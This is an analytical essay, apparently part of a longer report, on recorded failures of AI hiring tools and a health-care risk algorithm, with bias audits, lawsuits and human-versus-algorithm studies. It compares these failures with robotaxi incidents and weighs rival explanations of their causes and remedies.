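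Most of the Waymo failures described here would not appear in the crash comparisons. The school-bus violations that led to the recall caused no collisions, and the car in San Antonio was empty. Miles driven are also the wrong measure of exposure for such failures. To find out whether Waymo's cars are better than people at stopping for school buses, investigators would have to count how often each meets a stopped bus and how often each drives past it.

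## Recorded failures of hiring tools

A hiring tool's mistakes are harder to spot than a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus, because an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Developers lack the same information when they build the tool.

### What a hiring tool learns from

Suppose a company wants software to score applicants for a sales job. The developers train a model on past applications, each labeled "yes" or "no". A new applicant's score is the model's estimate of the chance that the label would be "yes". Recruiters can rank applicants by score or reject everyone below a cut-off.

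The company wants to know who would sell well, but it has sales figures only for the people it hired. It has a recruiter's decision for every applicant, so developers often train on that decision, or on another human judgment such as a manager's rating. This is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used as the training target in place of what the designer wants. Developers of a US health program similarly used patients' costs in place of how ill they were. A proxy label differs from a shortcut, which is a wrong feature, because the target itself is wrong, even when it accurately records what the recruiter did.

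### Two equally able groups

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 300 in each group would do the job well. In the past, recruiters hired 20% of applicants from group A and 10% from group B. The developers delete the group field before training. But one phrase, perhaps the name of a club, appears on 90% of group B's résumés and 10% of group A's. Recruiters paid no attention to this phrase.

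| Résumés | From A | From B | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 100 | 900 | 110 | 11% |
| Without the phrase | 900 | 100 | 190 | 19% |

A model trained on these decisions gives a score of 11% to résumés with the phrase and 19% to the rest. The average score is then 18.2% for group A and 11.8% for group B, so one phrase has brought back 6.4 points of the 10-point gap. If the words on a résumé identify the applicant's group correctly in a share $q$ of cases, the gap in average scores is

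$$10\,(2q-1)^2 \text{ points.}$$

Real résumés contain many such clues. If together they identify the group 99% of the time, the gap is 9.6 points, and deleting any single phrase makes little difference.

Ranking applicants by score can make the gap between the groups wider than it was under the recruiters. Suppose the company gives its 300 interview places to the applicants with the highest scores. The 1,000 people without the phrase tie for the highest score, so the company picks among them at random and interviews about 270 people from group A and 30 from group B. The interview rates are 27% and 3%. A real model's scores would also depend on skills, which vary within each group, so the effect would usually be smaller.

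The developers' test would not reveal any of this, because the test labels come from the same recruiters.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure of such a gap is the selection-rate ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For the recruiters' past decisions it is

$$\frac{10\%}{20\%} = 0.5.$$

Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the company would have had to hire 160 people from group B instead of 100. The ranking above has a ratio of 0.11.

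The rule is crude. If ten people from each group apply and the company hires two from A and one from B, the ratio is again 0.5, but one different decision would have made the rates equal. Selection rates of 50% for group A and 41% for group B pass with a ratio of 0.82, although 90 more of every 1,000 applicants from group B would have succeeded at group A's rate. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is necessary for the job.

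New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits with these ratios. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit may be legal. But an employer whose tool has a bad ratio has the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

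Federal support for this kind of test has weakened. The test is based on the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination.

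### St George's Hospital Medical School

A clear case of software copying a biased label dates from the late 1970s, when a vice dean at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until its gradings correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

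The application form did not record race, so the program used names and places of birth instead. According to *IEEE Spectrum*'s history of the case, the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. After two doctors at the school raised concerns, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated and in 1988 found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

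Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, pointed out that the program had added no new bias to the staff's decisions. It passed the obvious test of agreeing with human experts, but that meant it reproduced their bias. St George's also had a larger share of students with non-European names than most other London medical schools. Staff at other schools may have discriminated more, but they had no program whose weights an investigator could read.

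### Amazon's abandoned résumé model

The evidence about Amazon is much thinner. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. They said that a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh had worked since 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

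By 2015, Amazon had realized that its models did not rate candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One source said that the models favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate through other terms. The same problem remains in the worked example after one phrase is deleted.

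All of these details come from the unnamed sources. Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems. It said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute the sources' claim that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

Dastin reports that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men, but does not specify the label. The report therefore does not establish that the models copied biased hiring decisions, although people often cite the case as proof of this. A shortage of women would not by itself lead the models to penalize the word "women's". If 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each, the word does not help predict who gets hired. The label must have favored men in some way, either because Amazon had hired them at a higher rate or because the models were built to find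 résumés like those of its existing engineers. Goodman assumes the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union.

Poor recommendations, as well as bias, led Amazon to end the project. The sources said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that the results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

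### A cut-off that somebody wrote

iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, often appears in lists of AI bias cases. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that in 2020 its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. One woman discovered the cut-off by sending the same application twice. With her real date of birth she was rejected at once, and with a later one she got an interview offer. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing.

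According to the EEOC's account, someone typed in the ages and the program applied them correctly to everyone, so no machine learning was involved. Better training data could not have prevented this, and the remedy is to delete the rule. The case belongs in a record of harm from automated hiring, but researchers should not count it as a failure of machine learning.

### Mobley v. Workday

The largest current lawsuit is against Workday. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. The rulings up to June 2026 settle who may sue and on what grounds. HR Dive (2026) and Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* report the latest of these rulings.

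| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday can face disparate-impact claims as an agent of the employers. The claim that it discriminated on purpose fails. |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 or over may receive notice of the age claim and join it. |
| March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law can proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. |

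No court has found that Workday's tools are biased. To win the May 2025 ruling, Mobley needed only "substantial allegations" that the applicants were in a similar position. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes this standard as close to plausibility and explains that the only consequence is a notice to people who might want to join the case. The OECD's incident monitor, AIM, overstates the June ruling, in which the judge only allowed the claims to continue. The generated summary in its entry, *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), states that a judge "largely upheld claims that the AI system violated anti-discrimination laws".

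According to the complaint, Workday's algorithms train only on a company's existing employees, which would give them a proxy label like the one in the worked example. Workday disputes this. It says one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match from "strong" to "low". If that is all the tool does, it may not depend on past hiring decisions.

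Workday also told HR Dive that its tools are "not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. Even if that is true, a model can treat groups differently by using information correlated with those traits. The plaintiffs point to possible examples of such information. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs allege in their amended complaint that the tools used employment gaps and patterns of medical leave. The judge had earlier dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it contained no facts about how the tools discriminated.

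A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Competitive office jobs presumably have lower rates. If an applicant has a 2% chance each time, independently, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 13%, so many people would have Mobley's experience without any discrimination. The plaintiffs say some of the rejections came within hours, which suggests automation, but a simple question about qualifications could produce an automatic rejection.

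In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday filed its reply on November 10, along with a request to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The company also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

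Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat the rejections as proof, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. If a feature raised the rejection rate from 95% to 97%, applicants would describe both sets of employers in much the same way. Detecting the difference would require analyzing the scores and ages of many similarly qualified applicants, and nobody has published such an analysis. The hearing on both motions is on March 9, 2027.

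### The Eightfold suit

Atherton lists incident 1575 in the AI Incident Database as "Eightfold AI Hiring Tools Allegedly Secretly Scored Job Applicants for Employers". Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron. The date on the record, January 20, 2026, is the day two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed their lawsuit.

*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from sources such as social media and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard low scorers before any person reads their applications. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, and that the law therefore entitles applicants to see them and correct mistakes. Eightfold has denied scraping social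 media.

The suit is about secrecy and, as the National Law Review points out, does not claim that the scores are biased. Incident 1575 is therefore not evidence of bias or brittleness, even though it is listed in a catalogue of AI harms. If applicants gain the right to see their scores, outsiders will have far more evidence about how such tools behave, which could help show whether they are biased or brittle. The case moved to federal court. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) listed it there in April, and Mills still described it as active in October. No court has ruled that Eightfold broke the law.

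### Audits of language models

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same résumé under different names. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the names.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports an early large audit of three models that turn texts into embeddings. The audit used the embeddings to rank more than 500 résumés by how closely they matched job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%. These are percentages of statistical tests, not applicants. With millions of comparisons, even a small difference can be significant, so the figures indicate how consistent the bias was more than how large it was.

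Audits of chatbots have since found a different pattern. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

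Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Every model favored the women, who won about 57% of the comparisons overall. Most models also favored whichever résumé came first, and position had a larger effect than gender. When the models rated résumés one at a time, the advantage for women almost vanished. An employer could get a different result from the same model by presenting the résumés differently.

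A model that seems unbiased in a simple test can also show bias in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with the kind of simple test in which an instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Where bias appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men in every model tested.

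A 12-point gap can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the overall interview rate. Rates of 72% and 60% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, while 32% and 20% give 0.63, which fails. Of the hiring results here, the 12-point gap comes closest to brittleness, because the models treated candidates equally under test conditions but not under more realistic ones.

The models also inferred race from clues such as the candidate's college, without mentioning it in their written reasoning. This supports the Workday plaintiffs' point that a college can reveal race to a model, but the bias was in the opposite direction from the one they allege. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias more by changing the models' internal workings than by changing the instructions given to them. They found the patterns of activity that corresponded to race and gender and neutralized them, which brought the gap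 below 2.5 points in all their tests and usually below one.

Nobody has isolated why the direction of bias reversed between the 2024 audit and the later ones. Embedding models measure similarity between texts, while developers train chatbots to follow instructions and usually to avoid discrimination, and that training may overcorrect. The studies also used different résumés and prompts. All the models tested are now old, so an employer can't rely on these results to predict even the direction of bias in a current tool.

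Applicants have started to write their résumés with the same models that employers use to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to favor résumés they generated. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Testing a hiring tool on résumés from before chatbots would not have revealed this bias.

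### People who follow the recommendation

Workday stresses that people at its customers make the decisions, and Amazon's recruiters reportedly never relied on the ratings alone. How much this protects applicants depends on how independently people judge. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 528 people to choose candidates for interviews in 16 occupations. Participants received recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled, and the main candidates had equally good résumés.

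Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favored one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even when they thought the AI's advice was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes.

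Participants lost nothing by following the AI, because the candidates were equally qualified and no real job was at stake. Recruiters might resist more when the recommended person is plainly worse, or less when they have hundreds of applications to get through. In the worked example, if recruiters follow the ranking for 90% of applicants and interview 15% of the rest without bias, the interview rates for groups A and B become 25.8% and 4.2% instead of 27% and 3%. The final human decision therefore changes very little.

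### Whether people do better

Defenders of hiring software reply that human screeners are also biased, and strong evidence supports this. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted roughly 24% of applicants overall, but the rate was about 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with distinctively Black names than for those with distinctively white names. An and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in chatbots, although they estimated hiring from scores rather than measuring contacts from employers.

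*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2018) made a fairer comparison by testing people and software on the same applicants, in a field experiment at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. The model had learned from the company's past decisions. Candidates it selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer than those selected by people, and they were more productive once hired. The gains came largely from unconventional candidates, such as those without referrals or a degree from an elite college.

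This seems to contradict the worked example, in which a model trained on biased decisions repeats them. Cowgill attributes the difference to human screeners being inconsistent. On some days they let through people they would normally reject, and the later interviews show how good those people are. A model can learn from those exceptions. Without them, if screeners had rejected such candidates every time, it would have copied the bias or made it worse.

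*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides the best direct comparison by race. It uses applications for professional jobs at a large US company to compare recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of several algorithms. An ordinary model, trained to predict which interviewed applicants would be hired, chose people who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, but the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among its picks was half the recruiters' share or less. Another algorithm gave extra credit to applicants unlike those the company had interviewed before, because their prospects were less certain. It also chose people who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks, and it more than doubled the recruiters' share of Black and Hispanic applicants. The recruiters had never interviewed some of the applicants the algorithms chose, so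 the researchers had to estimate whether those applicants would have been hired.

Hiring software can be better or worse than people at judging the same applications, depending on what it is designed to predict and whether it ever selects unfamiliar kinds of candidates. Even when software and people are equally biased on average, it matters to applicants how many employers use the same software. Suppose ten employers each reject 80% of applicants. If they decide independently, about 11% of applicants are rejected by all ten. If they all use one model with the same settings, and it gives each applicant the same verdict every time, 80% are rejected by all ten. Workday says its customers configure the features themselves, which would make their verdicts less alike, but nobody has published figures on how often applicants rejected by one customer are rejected by the next.

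## What the vehicle and hiring failures have in common

A robotaxi that drives into floodwater and a résumé filter that marks down women do not look alike, but one argument traces both to the same cause. It has four premises:

1. The system relied on a regularity that held in its development data.
2. That regularity was not what mattered in use.
3. Testing on similar data could not reveal the problem.
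4. No independent safeguard caught it.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues offer some support for this. They regard fairness and robustness tests as essentially the same, because both put extra emphasis on cases too rare to affect average accuracy. On this view, an applicant from a small group and a flooded street are both part of the long tail.

### The premises against the record

In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, a crash that Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the road safety regulator NHTSA, describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. According to Cruise, a model had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly. The estimate would have worked for most buses, so a test set without articulated buses would not have exposed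 the fault.

Among the hiring cases, the admissions program at St George's fits this pattern best. It copied the staff's decisions, including their bias, so the obvious test, checking whether it agreed with the staff, would not have revealed the problem, and nobody stopped it for years.

Other cases fit this pattern less well. iTutorGroup's software learned nothing from data, since somebody typed in the age limits. Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, which is an ordinary design mistake. Waymo has not explained why its software only slowed the car in San Antonio, so outsiders can't say what regularity, if any, it relied on.

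Tests could also have revealed more than the argument assumes. Uber could have staged a pedestrian crossing the road at night, away from a crosswalk. Amazon reportedly found the bias in its résumé models by 2015 and later ended the project.

Safeguards failed in nearly every recorded harm, because a failure that a safeguard stops is much less likely to be recorded. This shared feature also doesn't explain why the safeguards failed. In Uber's case, the operator was looking at a phone, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Cruise's case, the lidar detected the bus, but the software discarded the data.

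| Case | Relied on a regularity in past data | Regularity was wrong for the job | Similar test data would miss it | No safeguard caught it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise and the articulated bus | Yes | Yes, for that bus | Probably | Yes |
| Uber in Tempe | Partly | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Waymo in San Antonio | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| St George's | Yes | Yes, from the start | Yes | Yes |
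| Amazon | Reportedly | Reportedly | Unknown | Apparently not |
| iTutorGroup | No | Does not apply | No | Yes |

The argument fits one vehicle case and one hiring case well. It is not specific to machine learning, because a person wrote the program at St George's and adjusted it by hand to match the staff's decisions.

### The wrong target or an unfamiliar situation

The most serious objection is that "not what mattered in use" covers two different problems. A hiring model that copies past decisions can fail even when this year's applications look just like last year's and it predicts the recruiters' decisions as accurately as it did in testing, because those decisions are the wrong target. The car in San Antonio was built for the right goal, safe travel, but its developers had not prepared it for water that deep on a fast road.

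The difference is easy to write down. As before, $R_P(f)$ is a model's expected error on data like the test data, and $R_Q(f)$ is its expected error in use, both measured against the recorded labels. Let $R^*_Q(f)$ be its error in use measured against what the developers want. Then

$$R^*_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \underbrace{\big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big]}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\big[R^*_Q(f) - R_Q(f)\big]}_{\text{wrong target}}.$$

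Suppose two models each have a 5% error rate in testing. One recognizes objects on the road, and its error rate rises to 25% in heavy rain. The other predicts recruiters' decisions and still gets only 5% of them wrong on new applications, but it is wrong about who would do the job well in 25% of cases. Both models end up with a 25% error rate on what matters, but the road model's extra 20 points come from the shift in conditions, while the hiring model's come from using recruiters' decisions as the target. Training on pictures of rainy streets could help the road model, whereas training on more decisions by the same recruiters would only make the hiring model better at copying them.

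Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that an ordinary test measures only $R_P(f)$ and misses both gaps. This is a good reason to distrust test scores in both fields, but two problems that the same test misses can have different causes.

A model that copies biased decisions is not brittle, since its performance has not dropped. But some vehicle failures involve a poor target, and some hiring failures involve a shift in conditions. Waymo's rule about keeping out of a school bus's way was a poor substitute for the legal duty to stop. The chatbots that Karvonen and Marks tested treated candidates equally in simple tests but not after the prompts became more realistic.

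### An algorithm that predicted cost

The failure of a health-care program falls between these two kinds. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developers had trained the program, without using race as an input, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

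The team had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The program looked fair when judged by cost, because patients with the median score went on to cost about the same, an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But it did not look fair when judged by illness. At the score above which the hospital automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

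The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

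Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. No real program could match this exactly, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the program had to predict. The team also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

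| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets seem reasonable, and each model predicted the other two outcomes fairly well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

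As in hiring, the program had the wrong target, and the patients it scored were familiar. As in the Cruise bus case, it relied on a pattern that generally held (sicker people cost more) but was less reliable for part of the population. The hospital could compare the scores with every patient's illness, a much better measure of what it wanted, while an employer has no job performance data for the people it rejected. The hospital's own data could therefore reveal the problem, as long as somebody compared the scores with something other than cost.

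Review by doctors, the human safeguard, did little to raise the share of Black patients enrolled. Doctors considered patients with scores above the 55th percentile for enrollment, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

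The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original target caused most of the bias, because the developers changed little else. The true gap may be larger than either figure, since people who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses.

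### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that companies and governments deploy AI products that do not work. They started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository and kept 283 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They then sorted the failures into four groups:

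- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance
- engineering failures, including poor design, bad data and missing safety features
- failures after deployment, caused by changed conditions, attacks or unplanned uses
- false or misleading claims about what a product can do

The groups contain ten types of failure, and lack of robustness is only one of them. Raji and colleagues list the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes under missing safety features, because the companies were testing unfinished products on public roads without adequate safeguards. A hiring tool that chose applicants at random would pass the four-fifths rule on average, yet they observe that audits concentrate on this rule and rarely mention whether a tool predicts anything useful.

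In one of their examples, a testing company responded to reports of cheating on English tests for UK visas by using a faulty voice recognition product to look for people who had taken the test for somebody else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started canceling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check these results.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the taxonomy and applies it to general-purpose AI, where people may rely too much on a product because they misunderstand what it can do.

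This account explains Amazon's project well, since the recommendations were reportedly almost random. It explains Waymo and iTutorGroup less well. Waymo's fleet has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so it works by any ordinary standard, even though one of its cars ended up in a creek. iTutorGroup's filter did exactly what it was programmed to do. Raji and colleagues also selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection cannot show how many products work.

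"Working" is hard to define. The health-care program did what its developers had trained it to do, but whether it worked depends on whether one judges it by cost or by illness. "It did not work" therefore often describes only the result, and investigators still have to find the cause.

### Organizations and oversight

A second rival account blames the organizations that build and run these systems. The NTSB's findings about Uber's risk assessment and oversight of operators support it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws on an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. The investigators blamed the company's handling of the aftermath on "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and a hostile attitude to regulators. The contractors who provided remote assistance apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately,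 but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

These faults explain why the public learned the truth late, but not why the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact or failed to detect a person under the car. Better managers might have demanded a test of that situation, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

The best evidence for the organizational account comes from comparing St George's with Amazon. Both had software that disadvantaged certain applicants by following patterns in past data. Amazon looked for the problem and abandoned the project, while St George's used its program for years. These different responses determined how many people were harmed. The comparison has limits, because Amazon's models also made poor recommendations, which gave the company another reason to stop.

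Oversight that depends on a person's attention has its own weaknesses. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes an experiment that measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. Activity fell after about 20 minutes on average, even though the participants were driving the car themselves. A company that relies on an operator to watch an automated car all night should therefore expect lapses. Remote supervision can also fail. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and caused gridlock.

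### Reasoning by association

Neural networks guess from statistical patterns in past examples, which Cummings argues is no substitute for judgment when information is missing. Cummings gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022 and then stopped in the middle of the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car hit the robotaxi, and passengers in both cars were injured.

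This account comes closer than its rivals to describing a shared mechanism. A model that associates buses with a certain length and a model that associates the word "women's" with rejection have both learned what usually goes together without learning why. In Highways News' *Self-driving cars lack common sense, says Autobrains CEO*, Igal Raichelgauz, who heads the driving-software company, similarly blames the San Antonio flood incident on training cars with examples. But he sells a rival product, and the car had detected the water.

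The account has two problems. First, the same kind of learning is behind the successes, including most of Waymo's miles, so it can't by itself explain why a system fails in one place and not another. Cummings predicted in 2023 that language models would also struggle with basic tasks whenever the world differed from their training data, but large models now handle many such differences. Second, even a perfect reasoner would predict biased hiring decisions if its task were to predict what biased recruiters would decide. Better judgment about the world would not fix this unless the system were also allowed to evaluate the target it was given.

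Waymo accepts part of Cummings's diagnosis. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. He says a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the company's scale. Waymo therefore adds guardrails and combines cameras, lidar and radar. Axios notes that this argument also favors Waymo commercially, because competitors such as Tesla rely on cameras and a single network.

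### How the failures come to light

Bias in hiring is harder to detect than a vehicle crash, which happens at a specific time and place and usually has a witness. A single rejection looks the same whether the cause was bias, strong competition or a missing qualification, so somebody has to compare many applicants to find the bias.

The number of applicants needed depends on the size of the gap. If two groups have selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an investigator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

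$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

applicants from each group. For rates of 20% and 10%, that is about 200. For rates of 25% and 22.9%, close to the racial gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers, it is about 6,500. A large employer has that many applicants, but an individual applicant has one result and no access to the rest.

Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the health program's bias only because they had its inputs, scores and training target, as well as data on the patients' later health. They note that outside researchers rarely get such access. Paeth and colleagues describe harms spread over thousands of people as perhaps among the most important to identify and also the hardest. The companies may not see these harms either. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some diffuse harms can be detected only through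 reports from the people affected, who may not know that anything has happened.

In both hiring and driving, one person's experience can reveal some failures, while others emerge only as a pattern across many cases. One applicant exposed iTutorGroup's age limit with two applications, because the rule treated every application alike. Some vehicle faults, however, become clear only after many reports. Drivers whose cars brake suddenly for no reason may blame a shadow or themselves. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this "phantom braking" in two Tesla models, enough to prompt a letter to the company.

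Reports of repeated incidents also have to reach someone who collects them. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* cites a letter that Austin's school district sent Waymo in December 2025 about Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The district could notice a pattern because the violations all involved its own buses. No one is similarly placed to notice a pattern among job applicants who use the same software at different employers.

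Investigators can reconstruct a crash from the car's logs, but most claims about hiring tools rest on anonymous sources, untested allegations or experiments. Vehicle and hiring failures may therefore seem to have a common cause partly because nobody has enough detail about the hiring failures to see how they differ.

### What each account implies for prevention

If the shared problem is what ordinary tests miss, developers should also test cars in new places and conditions, and compare hiring tools' scores with how well people do the job. Employers could learn about people they would otherwise reject by having assessors who don't know the scores interview some of the applicants the tool ranks low.

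If the problem is products that do not work, sellers should have to prove that their products work. Raji and colleagues argue that existing US law already provides many of the tools to hold them to this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without showing that a company intended to deceive anyone, and an employer whose tool predicts nothing useful has a weak defense against a claim of disparate impact. Product liability law was less promising when they wrote, because no court had yet used it to hold a company liable for defective software. They also recommend that buyers set performance requirements and that developers use methods from aerospace to work out how a product might fail before releasing it.

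If the failures stem from how organizations are run, that supports outside oversight, prompt disclosure and giving staff the authority to stop a project. Cummings wants regulators to hire technical experts, define where AI systems may operate and issue permits accordingly. If learned associations are the weak point, developers also have to update models as new kinds of vehicle appear and add checks that do not depend on the same model.

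The remedies would have had different effects in the three cases whose causes are clearest:

| Remedy | Cruise and the bus | Health-care program | St George's |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | No help | No help | No help |
| Data from other places | Likely to help, if they include articulated buses | Little help while the target is cost | Little help if staff elsewhere have the same bias |
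| A better target | No help | Large, measured improvement | Likely to help, but hard to measure |
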